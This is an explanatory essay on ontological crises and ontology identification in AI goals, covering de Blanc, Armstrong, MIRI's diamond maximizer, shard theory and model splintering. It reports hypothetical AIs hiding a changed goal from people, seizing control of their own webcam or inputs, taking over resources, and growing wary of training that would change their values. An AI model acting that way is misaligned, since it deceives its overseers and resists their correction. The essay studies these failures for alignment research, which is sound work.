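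He suggests another way to set up the problem. Instead of switching between models, the agent could have one large model that covers all the possibilities, with utilities for only some of its states, and would have to extend the utility function to the rest. This removes the moment of crisis, but the agent still has to score states that its programmers never considered.

### Early objections

LessWrong's first thread about the paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, appeared on 21 May 2011 and drew only two comments. One commenter agreed that the problem was important but thought it involved too many hard philosophical questions for anyone to start looking for algorithms. They wondered whether de Blanc took his approach seriously or meant it only as a teaching example. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc, which suggests that he did not expect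 it to be the final answer.

The other commenter liked the idea of matching models by their predictions but asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is not symmetric, since $D(p\,\|\,q)$ and $D(q\,\|\,p)$ usually differ, and the commenter worried that an AI might behave erratically as it changed models. Nobody in the thread answered.

The asymmetry is probably harmless, because de Blanc always puts the model's own prediction first and the detour second. Swapping the roles of the two models also leaves the total unchanged. But the worry about repeated changes has some basis. Suppose the agent with the second-cell goal goes back to the four-cell model and translates its current utilities with $\phi^{-1}$. It gets

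$$(0,\; 0.851,\; 0.142,\; 0)$$

instead of the $(0, 1, 0, 0)$ it started with. Each further change could blur the goal a little more. De Blanc's plan to translate everything in advance avoids this, because every translation starts from the programmer's original function.

A longer critique appeared in a 2013 post, which its writer reposted on LessWrong in 2018. The post makes a minor objection and a major one. The minor objection is that the agent shouldn't need to construct $\phi$, because the evidence for a new model usually shows how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, limited relative speeds to the speed of light but also came with rules for combining speeds under that limit.

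The major objection is that $U \circ \phi$ may not be what the agent wants. For example, an agent might value position $x$ at $x$ on a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9. It then discovers that each position is really ten smaller ones, so the line runs from 0 to 99. The obvious map divides by ten and rounds down, which gives positions 30 to 39 a value of 3 and position 40 a value of 4. The agent gains nothing by moving from 30 to 39, then gains a point with one more step. A value that rises steadily along the line seems closer to the original goal.

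The post proposes choosing among utility functions for the new model. Each candidate has to agree with the old function on average, so the values of positions 30 to 39 must average 3. The agent then picks the candidate that is most probable according to its *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about what its utility function should be like. It might favour functions that are smooth, symmetrical or simple to compute. For the line, a smooth solution is

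$$U'(y) = \frac{y - 4.5}{10}$$

which rises steadily and has the required averages. The post itself suggests $y/10$, which is higher by a constant 0.45 and so leads to the same choices.

A commenter replied that the staircase is not inevitable, because de Blanc's map is stochastic. If the probabilities change gradually from one new position to the next, so do the utilities. This is correct, and the half credit for the middle cell is an example. But the smoothing depends on how well the models predict each other, and the owner of the goal may want something else. For example, an owner who needs the agent right next to the left end wants a sharp boundary.

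Meta-preferences could express this difference if somebody supplied the right ones. According to the post, that is the designer's job. In its example, a robot prefers a sure amount of some resource to a gamble on twice as much. If the robot later discovers a new resource, only its meta-preferences, or knowledge of how the two resources relate, can make it equally cautious about the new one.

Relativity also shows the limits of the minor objection. The 2018 blog post *Ontological Crises* describes an AI whose programmer believed that only people who exist now matter morally. The programmer assumed Newtonian physics, where "now" means the same thing everywhere. The AI accepts changes to its ethics only from the programmer, who has since died, and it must make decisions about people in distant galaxies using a relativistic model.

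In relativity, two observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events are happening now. If their relative speed is $v$, which is small compared with the speed of light $c$, then at a distance $d$ they disagree by about

$$\Delta t = \frac{vd}{c^2}$$

For a galaxy 2.5 million light years away and a relative speed of 30 kilometres per second, the disagreement is about 250 years. Two copies of the AI could therefore agree on all the facts but disagree about whether someone in that galaxy matters yet. According to the post, even Earth's rotation could make distant people start or stop mattering morally.

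The AI has several options. It could use its own frame of reference, which stays closest to what the programmer wrote, or choose one standard frame for everybody. It could count only people whose births it could in principle have observed by now. It could also conclude that the programmer's rule fails to serve its purpose, and guess what the programmer would have chosen instead. The post describes all the options it considers as somewhat counterintuitive. Physicists know exactly how Newton's physics relates to Einstein's, but that does not settle which version of "now" the programmer cared about.

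### When translation fails

Stuart Armstrong, writing on LessWrong in October 2011, thought de Blanc's approach was sensible and asked what would happen if such methods failed. In his example, which also involved relativity, an AI with the goal of maximizing pleasure over time learns that clocks do not all run at the same rate. Depending on how its goal changes, it might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light or forbid them to move.

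Both results are easy to reproduce. At 99% of the speed of light, 80 years of a traveller's life last about 567 years by clocks on Earth. If the AI multiplies the traveller's pleasure by the time that passes on Earth, fast travel makes a happy life count for more. If it counts the time people experience before some fixed date on Earth, travellers experience less, so the AI would prefer everyone to stay still.

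Armstrong sorted the possible failures by how dangerous he thought they were:

| Result of the crisis | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The AI no longer understands the world | Very unlikely | None |
| Its utility is scrambled and beyond its influence | Likelihood uncertain | Low |
| Its utility is scrambled but it can influence it | People may be able to detect the change | Very high |
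| Its utility resembles the old one with a lot of noise | The change is hard to detect | Maximal |
| Its utility resembles the old one with a little noise | Some safety precautions may still work | High |

He considered the first outcome very unlikely because the AI's own observations and reasoning would probably have caused the crisis, and an AI clever enough to find a better model should be able to use it. He thought a noisy version of the old goal was worse than a bizarre new one because people would have more trouble noticing the change.

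One commenter doubted this ranking, arguing that even an AI with a completely scrambled goal would benefit from keeping the people around it happy. If it were as clever as a human, it would therefore have a reason to hide the change, and bizarre goals would be no easier to detect than slightly wrong ones.

Commenters also questioned the low danger rating for an AI that cannot influence its utility. Armstrong had in mind an AI whose goals depend on tiny details it could not control, such as the exact arrangement of the molecules in a gas, and he expected it to stop acting. Commenters objected that it would instead look for any slight chance of making a difference. For example, an AI that only wanted to move one speck of dust in a distant galaxy, and only if some very unlikely condition held there, might still take over everything within reach in case the speck existed. Armstrong answered that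 he meant goals that were impossible to influence, not just very difficult, because any action that helped in one unlikely world would do harm in another.

Another commenter thought that Armstrong was picturing a confused person who falls over. Software with an undefined goal might behave very differently, because its parts could keep working. For example, a memory-management subsystem that pursued its own small objectives to serve the main goal might end up directing the AI's behaviour after the main goal had become meaningless. The AI would shut down safely only if its designers had planned for this.

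The most fundamental objection to the idea of an ontological crisis was that an AI can never leave its ontology if its beliefs and utility function share that ontology from the start. Surprising evidence will either make it more and more confused or lead it to build an explanation from the concepts it has. Its utility function will still apply, but may no longer refer to what the designers intended. In de Blanc's paper, by contrast, the agent explicitly moves from one ontology to another. The objection explains the failure differently but leaves the designers with the same problem. Armstrong later suggested that ontological crises and the failures of an AI outside its training environment might be the same problem, an idea related to his work on model splintering.

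### Ontological crises in people

De Blanc ends his paper by noting that people face ontological crises too. He suggests finding out what mental procedures they use to resolve them, since this could help with building agents that serve human values. A commenter on Armstrong's post asked why such crises do not seem to happen to humans. The answer was that they do, but the effects are smaller because human minds are less malleable than a self-improving AI. People are also slow to notice the change, because they judge it by their new values.

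Dai takes up de Blanc's question in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*. He is not sure that people have such procedures, since they mostly keep their everyday model. His example of a value that depends on this model is selfishness. A person can be selfish just by treating the object labelled "self" in the model differently from everything else. An AI that represents the world as particles has no such label and would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish. The human method is therefore little help to a machine that replaces its model.

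Dai also considers the possibility that no good translation exists. Human values did not evolve to survive a change of ontology, so people may be no better off than his spare-change robot, which crashed. He thinks nihilism, the view that nothing really matters, deserves more serious attention for this reason.

Some readers did not see a crisis. One remarked that learning about the atoms in apples had never made it harder to eat them. Another, who had no daily trouble applying morality, asked for concrete examples. Dai offered the questions of when a fetus or baby can feel pain and whether animals can. The reader still saw no crisis and was content to treat a fetus's pain as a matter of degree. This avoids a sharp line, but another participant pointed out that someone making a decision would still need to know how much weight to give the pain. Dai told the reader that most people do not have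 to deal with the problem yet, and that he had used the word "crisis" because de Blanc had already used it for a similar problem in AIs.

Other readers returned to the loss of religious faith, which Dai had dismissed as a minor change of ontology. One asked about a believer for whom avoiding God's displeasure comes before everything else. If God disappears from the believer's model of the world, concerns that had never affected a decision would then determine every decision. The reply was that hardly anyone ranks their values so strictly, since religious people often break what they take to be God's commands, and that most people have other values to fall back on. Anyone who did rank them this way would probably keep obeying, because even a tiny chance that God exists would outweigh everything else.

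Free will raises the question of what counts as successfully resolving a crisis. Many people's morality assumes a kind of free will that physics does not seem to allow. One commenter observed that some of these people deny that humans are purely physical, others revise their idea of free will, and others give it up. Each group can claim to have resolved the crisis, but none can prove it to the others. As an example of a crisis, one reader described going from believing that science describes reality to treating it as a tool for making predictions. Dai asked whether this had changed the domain of the reader's utility function and, if so, how the reader had obtained the new one. By that standard, many dramatic changes of belief are not ontological crises.

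One commenter argued that human preferences never become undefined, because one physical process turns the state of the world into a person's model of it and another turns that model into a judgement. Combining the two gives a rule that scores the world directly, whatever the world turns out to consist of. This resembles de Blanc's $U \circ \phi$, with the person's brain and senses providing the map $\phi$.

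This rule's weakness is that it includes the person's mistakes. In the earlier two-pill example, the pill that convinces you that your dying friend is well would score higher than the one that cures him. The commenter accepted that people who saw their preferences written out this way would want to correct them, and considered this the real difficulty. Someone else asked how the rule could apply to every possible state of the world, including states with no one to form a model. The commenter answered that as people learn more about the world, they learn how their judgements depend on it.

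Dai ends his post by hoping that one general procedure for moving between ontologies might solve many ethical problems at once. A reader thought the difficulty was having too many answers. If the only requirement is that the robot still collects change in an ordinary house, many translations will satisfy it, and they can differ completely in places the robot has never been.

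## Ontology identification and the diamond maximizer

De Blanc started with a goal that worked and asked how to repair it after the agent's model changed. But when an agent learns its model from experience, its designers have to write the goal before that model exists. By 2015, alignment researchers were using *ontology identification* to mean the problem of making such a goal refer to the right part of the model.

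### A goal for a model that does not exist yet

Hibbard's two-step method, in which the agent learns a model and then evaluates the state of that model, depends on this kind of attachment. How a designer can specify the goal depends on what they know about the environment beforehand. Hibbard notes that a designer knows the environment of chess completely and can state the goal directly in the agent's model. A designer who knows nothing about the environment can't write a model-based goal. The physical world falls in between, because designers know that it contains people and buildings but not how the agent will represent them. They therefore write a specification for the agent to match against its model later.

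Hibbard works through an example with three on/off variables, which we can picture as lights. The agent sees two of them. At every step:

- the hidden light copies what the first visible light showed one step earlier;
- the second visible light copies what the hidden light showed one step earlier;
- the first visible light comes on if exactly one of the other two was on, except that 1% of the time it does the opposite.

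The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the state of a certain light. The designer has not seen the agent's model, so the goal identifies the light only as the variable in the environment that the agent does not observe.

The visible lights usually repeat a cycle of seven steps. On–off leads to off–off at one point in the cycle and to on–on at another, so the next step must also depend on something unseen. Hibbard argues that the shortest model to fit the evidence has exactly one hidden variable, so the specification picks out the intended one. The agent can deceive itself by overriding its own view of the lights, but it has no reason to, because it would then miss the occasional breaks in the pattern and guess less accurately.

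The specification works because only one thing fits it. Hibbard acknowledges that a learned model might contain no hidden variable, or several. He also expects real agents to keep learning, so the same specification could match different things at different times. If the agent found evidence of a second hidden light, the specification would fit both lights, and the goal would give no reason to prefer the original. For practical goals, such as keeping a particular person healthy, he imagines specifications with names, addresses and photographs. He leaves the matching to recognition algorithms that he does not describe.

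### Goals stated in physics

Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, argues that stating an AI's goal in terms of physics to avoid the matching problem would keep the goal well defined but make it useless. He imagines an AI that aims to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then reaches a complete scientific understanding of people and finds no souls. Tegmark thinks that a goal such as making human life as meaningful as possible could fail in the same way.

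He believes that only goals about physical quantities, such as energy, entropy or the arrangement of particles, are sure to stay well defined as an AI becomes more intelligent. None of his candidates is attractive. Maximizing entropy, for example, would lead to a uniform universe in which nothing changes. Humans are not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so an AI with such a goal could probably do better by replacing them.

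Tegmark is too confident about physical quantities. A goal about the arrangement of particles is well defined only in a model that contains particles, and he himself notes that the laws of physics are not fully known. The temperature agent's goal was also about a physical quantity.

He also worries that an AI might fully understand its goal and still drop it. People know that evolution gave them a sex drive for reproduction, yet they use contraceptives. Hibbard, by contrast, proves that an agent will never choose to change its utility function if it changes itself only when its current function gives the change a strictly higher score. But the proof assumes that the function can score every possible history, and an AI that has stopped believing in souls no longer has such a function.

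### MIRI's version of the problem

The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), introduces ontology identification by asking how to measure an agent's performance. One well-known measure of machine intelligence adds up the rewards the agent observes, so it favours agents that seize control of their own observations. A better measure would score what happens in the world. But an agent like AIXI models the world as a computer program, whereas people state goals in terms of things like money or diamonds.

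Soares and Fallenstein therefore ask how to find the ontology of a given goal inside a given model of the world, and which kinds of model make this possible. The second question was new, because de Blanc had taken both of his models as given. If some kinds of model are easier to search, designers could build an agent that learns only those.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) considers an agent that learns its goal from examples. MIRI's announcement *New report* (2015) presents it as the last of six papers that explain the agenda. In its example, programmers train a system to produce diamond, labeling each training outcome with the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The system first models the world as atoms, and the programmers write a tool that finds those atoms in the model. When the system later adopts a nuclear model of protons, neutrons and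 electrons, the tool no longer finds any carbon.

The system doesn't necessarily stop, because it may not be completely certain of its new physics. Let $\varepsilon$ be the small probability it still gives to worlds with fundamental carbon atoms, and let $V(a)$ be the amount of diamond it expects action $a$ to produce in those worlds. The tool counts no diamond in any other world, so the expected utility of the action is

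$$EU(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\times 0 + \varepsilon\,V(a)$$

Only $V(a)$ differs between actions, so the system ranks them by their effects in worlds that it considers almost impossible, even if $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion.

Soares suggests that once the system has a better model, it could go back to its training examples, work out what the labels had been describing, and attach the values to that. In the diamond case, it would ideally conclude that nuclei with six protons are the real carbon atoms. He considers this approach promising but thinks formalizing it will require new ideas.

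### Why diamond?

*Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) made the diamond example an open problem of its own. The task is to describe a program that would create about as much diamond as physically possible if run on an enormous computer. A failure to specify human values might be due only to their complexity, but diamond is simple. If nobody can specify even a diamond maximizer, there must be some other obstacle, and it can't be a lack of computing power, because the problem assumes an unlimited amount.

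Yudkowsky defines a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. It counts as diamond while it has covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a whole history of the universe is

$$U = \sum_i \tau_i$$

where $\tau_i$ is the total time that carbon atom $i$ spends in this condition, according to a clock that moves with it. A one-carat diamond contains about $10^{22}$ atoms, so it earns about $10^{22}$ atom-years for every year it lasts. Observers who move at different speeds agree on this total, which avoids the trouble with clocks in Armstrong's example of the pleasure-maximizing AI.

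Even this definition was easy to get wrong. One reader, Malcolm Ocean, quoted a version that required bonds to three other carbon atoms and asked whether the number should be four. Carbon atoms with three carbon neighbours form graphite, so a machine that followed that version perfectly would have filled the universe with graphite instead of diamond.

Yudkowsky also describes an easier version, the *unreflective diamond maximizer*. Its computer is separate from the world it acts on, so it doesn't have to reason about itself as a physical object, and it faces no other agents that predict its choices. He thinks ontology identification is plausibly the main difficulty left. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented that he doubted that making diamonds was much easier than the problem people really care about.

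### Why AIXI has nowhere to look for diamond

The most detailed analysis is *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, the website Yudkowsky founded to explain such topics. The philosopher Pärnpuu (2016) credits the page to Yudkowsky in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, but notes that others could edit it.

The page distinguishes an *unknown substrate* from an *unknown representation*. When the substrate is unknown, nobody knows what diamonds are ultimately made of, because physics may not have found the most fundamental level yet. When the representation is unknown, the programmer knows what diamonds are but cannot find them in the agent's model. Only the second problem can arise when everyone's physics is correct.

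One problem with AIXI is that nobody knows how its programs represent the world. A variant called *AIXI-tl* considers only programs shorter than $l$ bits that finish within time $t$, so a large enough computer could run it. If it has a webcam, its programs predict the camera's next bits. Programmers know what those bits mean, but AIXI-tl treats the rest of each program as a black box. The best program might model every atom in the room in a format nobody knows how to read.

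The right program might not even have a recognizable model. On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines one that simulates an entire universe, finds an advanced civilization in it and gets that civilization to predict the webcam's bits. To count real diamonds, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe and then the civilization's thoughts, which would help only if those thoughts included an estimate of the diamond around AIXI-tl. Rewarding pictures of diamonds wouldn't solve the problem, because AIXI-tl could take over the webcam and feed itself pictures.

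### AIXI-atomic

Suppose instead that the programmers fix the representation in advance. They know about atoms but not about nuclei, and they write the agent's models in a simple code. The code represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. To measure diamond, the agent counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.

*AIXI-atomic* is a version of AIXI-tl that considers only universes in this code. Yudkowsky assumes away several difficulties. The agent's computer appears in each simulated universe, and the agent has a fixed rule for turning the simulated light that reaches its webcam into predicted data. It then does the following:

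1. It gives each possible atomic universe a starting probability.
2. It adjusts those probabilities as webcam data arrive.
3. For each action, it counts the diamond that would result in every universe and averages the counts by probability.
4. It takes the action with the highest average over some period.

The utility function works in every universe that the agent can imagine, so it can never receive the wrong kind of input.

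AIXI-atomic then sees the results of quantum experiments. It can only consider universes made of classical atoms, and no ordinary universe of that kind would produce these results. The simplest explanation available to it is a gigantic computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. AIXI-atomic concludes that it is watching a simulation. Nothing in the simulation consists of fundamental carbon atoms, so the agent doesn't count any of it as diamond and tries to maximize diamond in the universe that contains the computer.

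No such universe exists. Yudkowsky does not claim to know how the agent would behave, but it would have no reason to make the diamonds its programmers wanted. He compares it to an agent that believes in quantum universes but gives them all the same utility. By Soares's equation above, that agent would behave the same way, choosing its actions only by their effects on fundamental carbon.

AIXI-atomic explains surprising evidence with the concepts it already has and never leaves its ontology, as one of Armstrong's readers had predicted in 2011. Unlike the temperature agent, it never finds that its goal is undefined, so its programmers would get no error message.

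A designer today could write the hypotheses in terms of quantum fields. Yudkowsky replies that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and something else may underlie them. If a design depends on present-day physics being final, he thinks its designers should at least clearly mark this as an assumption.

### Utility rebinding

A sensible diamond maximizer would accept the evidence for nuclei and conclude that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons. It would redefine the terms of its utility function and keep making diamonds. Yudkowsky calls this *utility rebinding*, and wrote that nobody had even a candidate formula for it. However, de Blanc's map $\phi$ is a candidate for very small models.

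Yudkowsky expects an AI to discover more efficient ways to store what it already knows long before it finds new physical laws, and these discoveries could also break its utility function. A real agent would have what he calls a *multi-level map* rather than a picture of the world atom by atom. In such a map, an aeroplane has wings when the agent is thinking about flight and atoms when it is thinking about corrosion. The agent might stop listing the atoms in a crystal and record just the crystal's size and type. A utility function that counts atoms with four neighbours would then count none, although the agent's beliefs about physics had not changed.

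In 2015, nobody had a theory of probability for multi-level maps, even one that assumed unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky suggested starting with two levels, perhaps for a *half adder*, a small circuit that adds two binary digits. An agent could think of the circuit as arithmetic or as electronics. It would have to work out the electronic details only where they mattered and learn both levels from evidence. Soares also thought that describing goals would require levels above the atomic one, since people rarely think about atoms.

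*Embedded Agency*, which began as a series of illustrated posts in 2018, treats ontological crises as a question about world-models rather than values. An agent that is smaller than its world can't model every particle, so it needs high-level concepts such as tables and chairs. Standard probability theory doesn't adequately explain how these concepts relate to lower-level ones, and ontological crises are an especially interesting case of this problem. On this view, a good theory of multi-level models would answer much of the question about goals, though it might connect carbon to nuclei perfectly and still leave open which nuclei should count.

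### Models that people can read

Yudkowsky's main proposal follows from MIRI's second question. If AIXI's models are unreadable because any program can be a model, designers could restrict the agent to models written in a language they understand. He calls this a *transparent prior*, where a prior is the set of hypotheses and probabilities an agent starts with. The language would still have to be rich enough to express an explanation for any data the agent might receive.

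His simplest example is the *dynamic Bayesian network*, a model that lists variables and shows how each one depends on others over time. Hibbard's three lights form such a network. A network shows which variables influence which, whereas an arbitrary program may contain nothing that counts as the cause of a picture. The hope is that an agent using a suitable language would arrive at diamond as a natural category by itself. A separate program would then search the model for that category and repeat the search whenever the model changed.

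The search could work in two main ways:

- By description. The program might look for things that each contain six of three smaller kinds of thing and have bonds to four similar things in the shape of a tetrahedron.
- By cause. The program might look for whatever caused a set of labelled pictures of diamonds.

Each has problems. The description has to anticipate how the agent will represent carbon, and the pictures have many causes, including cameras and photographers. Christiano also pointed out that if an AI were advanced enough to reason about distant superintelligences, those superintelligences could simulate many copies of it, so that from its point of view the most probable cause of its pictures was whatever they wanted.

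Readability might also fail, because the agent's best network might simulate a quite different program, much as AIXI-atomic's best universe contained a giant computer. The diamonds would then be in the inner program, where the search could not find them.

Yudkowsky recommends a toy experiment in which an agent learns a simple network, finds a distant cause of its sensory data and acts on it. Hibbard's hidden-light example already meets most of these conditions, since the agent never observes the light and has to infer it from its effects on the two visible lights. In Yudkowsky's harder next step, new information changes the model, and the agent has to smoothly adjust what it is aiming for.

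### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Even an agent that finds the right part of its new model still has to decide exactly what its goal covers. An agent that knows only about atoms has one category for carbon. After it discovers neutrons, it can distinguish carbon-12, which has six, from carbon-14, which has eight. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds but is heavier. The old goal was defined without reference to neutrons, so it doesn't determine whether carbon-14 diamonds count.

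Yudkowsky's formal definition allows any number of neutrons, so it includes carbon-14. His sample description for the search, taken literally, requires exactly six neutrons, because neutrons would be one of its three smaller kinds of thing. It therefore excludes carbon-14 and also carbon-13, which makes up about 1% of natural carbon. A programmer could easily use either the definition or the description without noticing that they had made a choice.

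He argues that people face the same question about chimpanzees. People are used to valuing whole human minds, then learn that minds have parts. A chimpanzee has a smaller frontal cortex than a human. On his description, it can plan and feel empathy but lacks recursive language, in which phrases can contain other phrases. Rebinding a value can require a moral judgement even when everyone agrees on these facts. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities has to set the requirements, and those requirements determine how much chimpanzees matter.

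This is a strong argument against any purely technical translation. In de Blanc's corridor, nobody could tell from the structure of the two models why someone had wanted the agent in the second cell. In the diamond problem, the agent could know everything about neutrons and still not know whether its makers care about them. Yudkowsky hopes to separate out the technical part of the problem. A method might tie the goal to carbon-12, which clearly counts, and flag carbon-14 as a doubtful case for someone to decide.

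### Asking the programmers

When several parts of a model fit a goal, Yudkowsky would rather have the AI ask its programmers than pursue a weighted mixture of those parts, which is roughly what de Blanc's map does. But the AI has to know who its programmers are. If its goal system describes them in terms of carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, it can't find either the programmers or diamonds in that model. The programmers could define themselves as whatever sends messages through a certain input, but the AI could then take control of the input. Yudkowsky suggests describing them as the agents who caused the AI's code to exist, who might be easier to find in a readable model.

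A commenter on Arbital thought that this difficulty came from the way Yudkowsky set up the problem. The commenter argued that whatever method first taught the AI what a programmer is could teach it again under new physics. More likely, the AI's idea of a programmer would change along with its other beliefs and even help it interpret the new physics. Because diamond seems so easy to define, people are tempted to write the definition into the AI's world-model by hand, which the commenter considered a dead end even for diamonds. Six months later, the commenter still thought the objection was serious and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently raised it. When pressed, MIRI researchers gave a subtler, unpublished justification for the problem.

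The objection works well against AIXI-atomic, which nobody would build, but less well against the carbon-14 example, because an AI can learn perfectly what its programmers meant by "carbon" and still find that they had never considered neutrons. The commenter accepted that getting an AI to care about things in the real world was a genuine problem, but found this a strange way to describe it.

The discussion of *A sketch of a value learning sovereign*, a proposal for an AI that learns human values, raised a similar question about whether ontology identification needs separate study, since a method that correctly interprets human mistakes might also handle differences between a human's ontology and an AI's. The author mostly agreed that it might not, but thought easy versions of the problem were still useful for building AIs that carry out concrete physical tasks.

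In his thesis at the University of Tartu, Pärnpuu argued that "ontology identification" covers several problems that need different solutions. Some involve a more detailed model, as when a model of protons and neutrons replaces one that treats atoms as basic. Others involve context, such as a gesture that is harmless in one culture and offensive in another. The object of a goal can also turn out not to exist, as when someone searches for a sister they don't have. The diamond maximizer tests only the first kind of problem, and an easy case of it, because chemists know exactly how carbon relates to protons. A solution might not help Tegmark's AI, whose new model contains nothing that corresponds to a soul.

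### Can training keep an AI interested in diamonds?

By 2022, most researchers expected advanced AI to come from training large neural networks, whose concepts nobody writes by hand. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), alignment researcher Alex Turner told a story in which fairly simple training produces an AI that makes lots of diamonds. He chose diamonds for much the same reason as Yudkowsky, to avoid the complexity of human values. He counted the story as a success even if the AI kills everyone, as long as it really is pursuing diamonds. The AI only had to make many diamonds, not as many as possible, and Turner did not claim to have designed a diamond maximizer.

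In the story, a network first learns to predict large amounts of data, including images and text, and forms a concept of diamond along the way. It then imitates people who walk towards diamonds in a simulation. Finally, it receives rewards for approaching diamonds. Turner expects this to build a *diamond shard*, his term for a learned tendency that makes the network favour plans leading to diamonds. The programmers don't have to locate the concept in the network, because training strengthens whatever concept the network was using when it earned a reward.

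Another advantage, in Turner's view, is that the rewards in his story only have to be good enough in the situations that come up during training. A utility function has to give sensible scores to every plan an AI could imagine, which he considers hopeless.

Soares responded in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022) that training focused on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that heads towards diamonds, not a general intelligence. He also doubted that the network would learn the right goal. It might come to value glittering things, stones cut in particular styles, or being near diamonds rather than the existence of diamonds. All of these occur together in training, so the rewards wouldn't distinguish between them. Another critic worried that the people labelling the diamonds would make mistakes, and that the AI might learn to pursue whatever they labelled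 as diamond.

Turner asked why the network would value these things instead of diamonds rather than alongside them. An AI that cared about both would still make plenty of diamonds. He agreed that the diamond shard might not form properly and called this one of the main ways his story could fail, but he regarded it as a research question and expected fairly simple changes to the training to fix it.

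They also disagreed about what would happen as the AI became more capable and revised its own values. Turner's reasoning resembles Hibbard's proof. An AI that chooses mainly by how many diamonds will result would reject new values that leave out diamonds, because it would predict that adopting them leads to fewer diamonds. It would also learn to be careful about further training that might change what it wants.

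This argument applies to changes the AI can foresee and refuse. But a concept can also change through ordinary learning, without any decision to adopt new values. Suppose training had left the AI with a concept of diamond based partly on sparkle and hardness, and it later learned to sort materials by their atomic structure. It would have to decide whether a hard, sparkling stone with no carbon had ever been a diamond. The AI could see either answer as faithful to its old goal, but only one would be what Turner wanted.

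## Model splintering

A concept can stop working for an AI even without a major discovery in physics. For example, the concept of a diamond becomes unclear when the AI encounters a hard, sparkling stone that contains no carbon. In August 2020, Stuart Armstrong proposed the general name *model splintering* for such cases. Splintering happens when an AI or its designers move from one imperfect model to another and this leaves a concept or goal underdefined. Armstrong thought that most problems in AI safety were variants of it, though he was wary of any idea that seemed to fit everything.

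### The step from one model to the next

In many designs for advanced AI, researchers start from an ideal, such as AIXI's set of all possible programs, and then look for a practical approximation. They usually ask how close $M_i$, the agent's model at time $i$, is to the ideal. Armstrong thought they had neglected the step from $M_i$ to $M_{i+1}$, where a goal can lose its meaning.

When evidence for quantum physics arrives, AIXI moves weight from programs that reproduce classical observations to programs that reproduce quantum ones. It reweights programs in the same way after every observation, so nothing in its calculation distinguishes this shift from any other. AIXI's own goal survives the change, but a designer who wanted an agent to stop and check its goal at that point would need a signal that this idealized agent's formula doesn't provide.

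*Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff induction* compares a model to a language in which common situations have short descriptions and exotic ones have long descriptions full of caveats. After enough exotic situations occur, it becomes worthwhile to change the language, and this change is the splintering. AIXI never reaches that point because it measures program length in one fixed language.

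Armstrong also doubted that there was any ideal to approximate in ethics. Nobody has a complete moral theory that a programmer could implement, but people have rules of thumb and some sense of how to extend them to new cases. Extending a goal to the situations an AI will meet is also easier than defining it for every possible universe. If factory workers remove all the odd objects before a sorting robot sees them, the robot doesn't need a full theory of its categories.

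### Features, environments and probabilities

Armstrong writes a model as

$$M = (F, E, Q)$$

Here $F$ is a set of *features*, such as the pressure of a gas or the color of an object. $E$ is the set of *environments*, the combinations of feature values for which the model is supposed to work. For Newton's physics, these exclude extreme speeds and energies. $Q$ is a probability distribution used to predict some features from others.

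A new model $M^*$ is a *refinement* of $M$ if it covers everything $M$ covers and does at least as well by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. A map $q$ takes an environment in the new model to its description in the old one, often just by dropping the added details. The map applies only to $E^*_0$, the part of the new model's environments that the old model could describe.

The goal is a *reward function* $R$, which gives each environment a score, much as a utility function does. A *refactoring* of $R$ is a reward function $R^*$ for the new model that agrees with $R$ wherever the old model applied:

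$$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*)) \quad \text{for every } e^* \text{ in } E^*_0$$

This is close to de Blanc's $U \circ \phi$, but it doesn't constrain $R^*$ outside $E^*_0$, so many reward functions satisfy it. Armstrong narrows them down to *natural* refactorings, which are simple to define in terms of the new features and agree with the old reward at least approximately. If there isn't a unique natural refactoring, the refinement splinters the reward function.

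He admits that "simple" and "approximately" are loose terms, and he suggests measuring degrees of splintering instead of giving a yes or no. Under his definition, but not de Blanc's, an AI that finds several natural refactorings has a warning that its goal has become ambiguous. This warning could help with the hard-to-notice changes that worried Armstrong in 2011.

### From an ideal gas to a real one

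The ideal gas law relates four features of a gas, namely its pressure $P$, volume $V$, temperature $T$ and amount $n$, measured in moles:

$$PV = nkT$$

The constant $k$ is the same for every gas. Armstrong's refined model adds a feature, the volume that one mole of the gas's own molecules takes up. This makes it possible to use the van der Waals equation, which gives different results for different gases:

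$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nkT$$

The number $b$ is the new feature, and $a$ allows for the attraction between molecules. Using standard values for one mole of gas at 300 kelvin, about 27°C, the two equations give these pressures in atmospheres:

| Gas | In 25 litres | In 1 litre |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal gas | 0.985 | 24.6 |
| Nitrogen | 0.984 | 24.2 |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.981 | 22.1 |

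In the large container, the old model is accurate to within half a percent. The map $q$ leaves out which gas is present, so nitrogen and carbon dioxide at the same pressure, volume and temperature have the same description in the old model.

A goal does not always splinter when one description splits into several. The goal of keeping a tank at 24.6 atmospheres is easy to refactor because pressure is a feature of both models. But suppose an AI learned its goal from examples in large containers, where adding the amount of gas given by the ideal gas law produced the target pressure. Reaching the target pressure and adding the calculated amount of gas are both simple rules that fit the examples. In a one-litre tank of carbon dioxide, following the second rule leaves the pressure about 10% below the target, so this goal has splintered.

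### Bleggs and rubes

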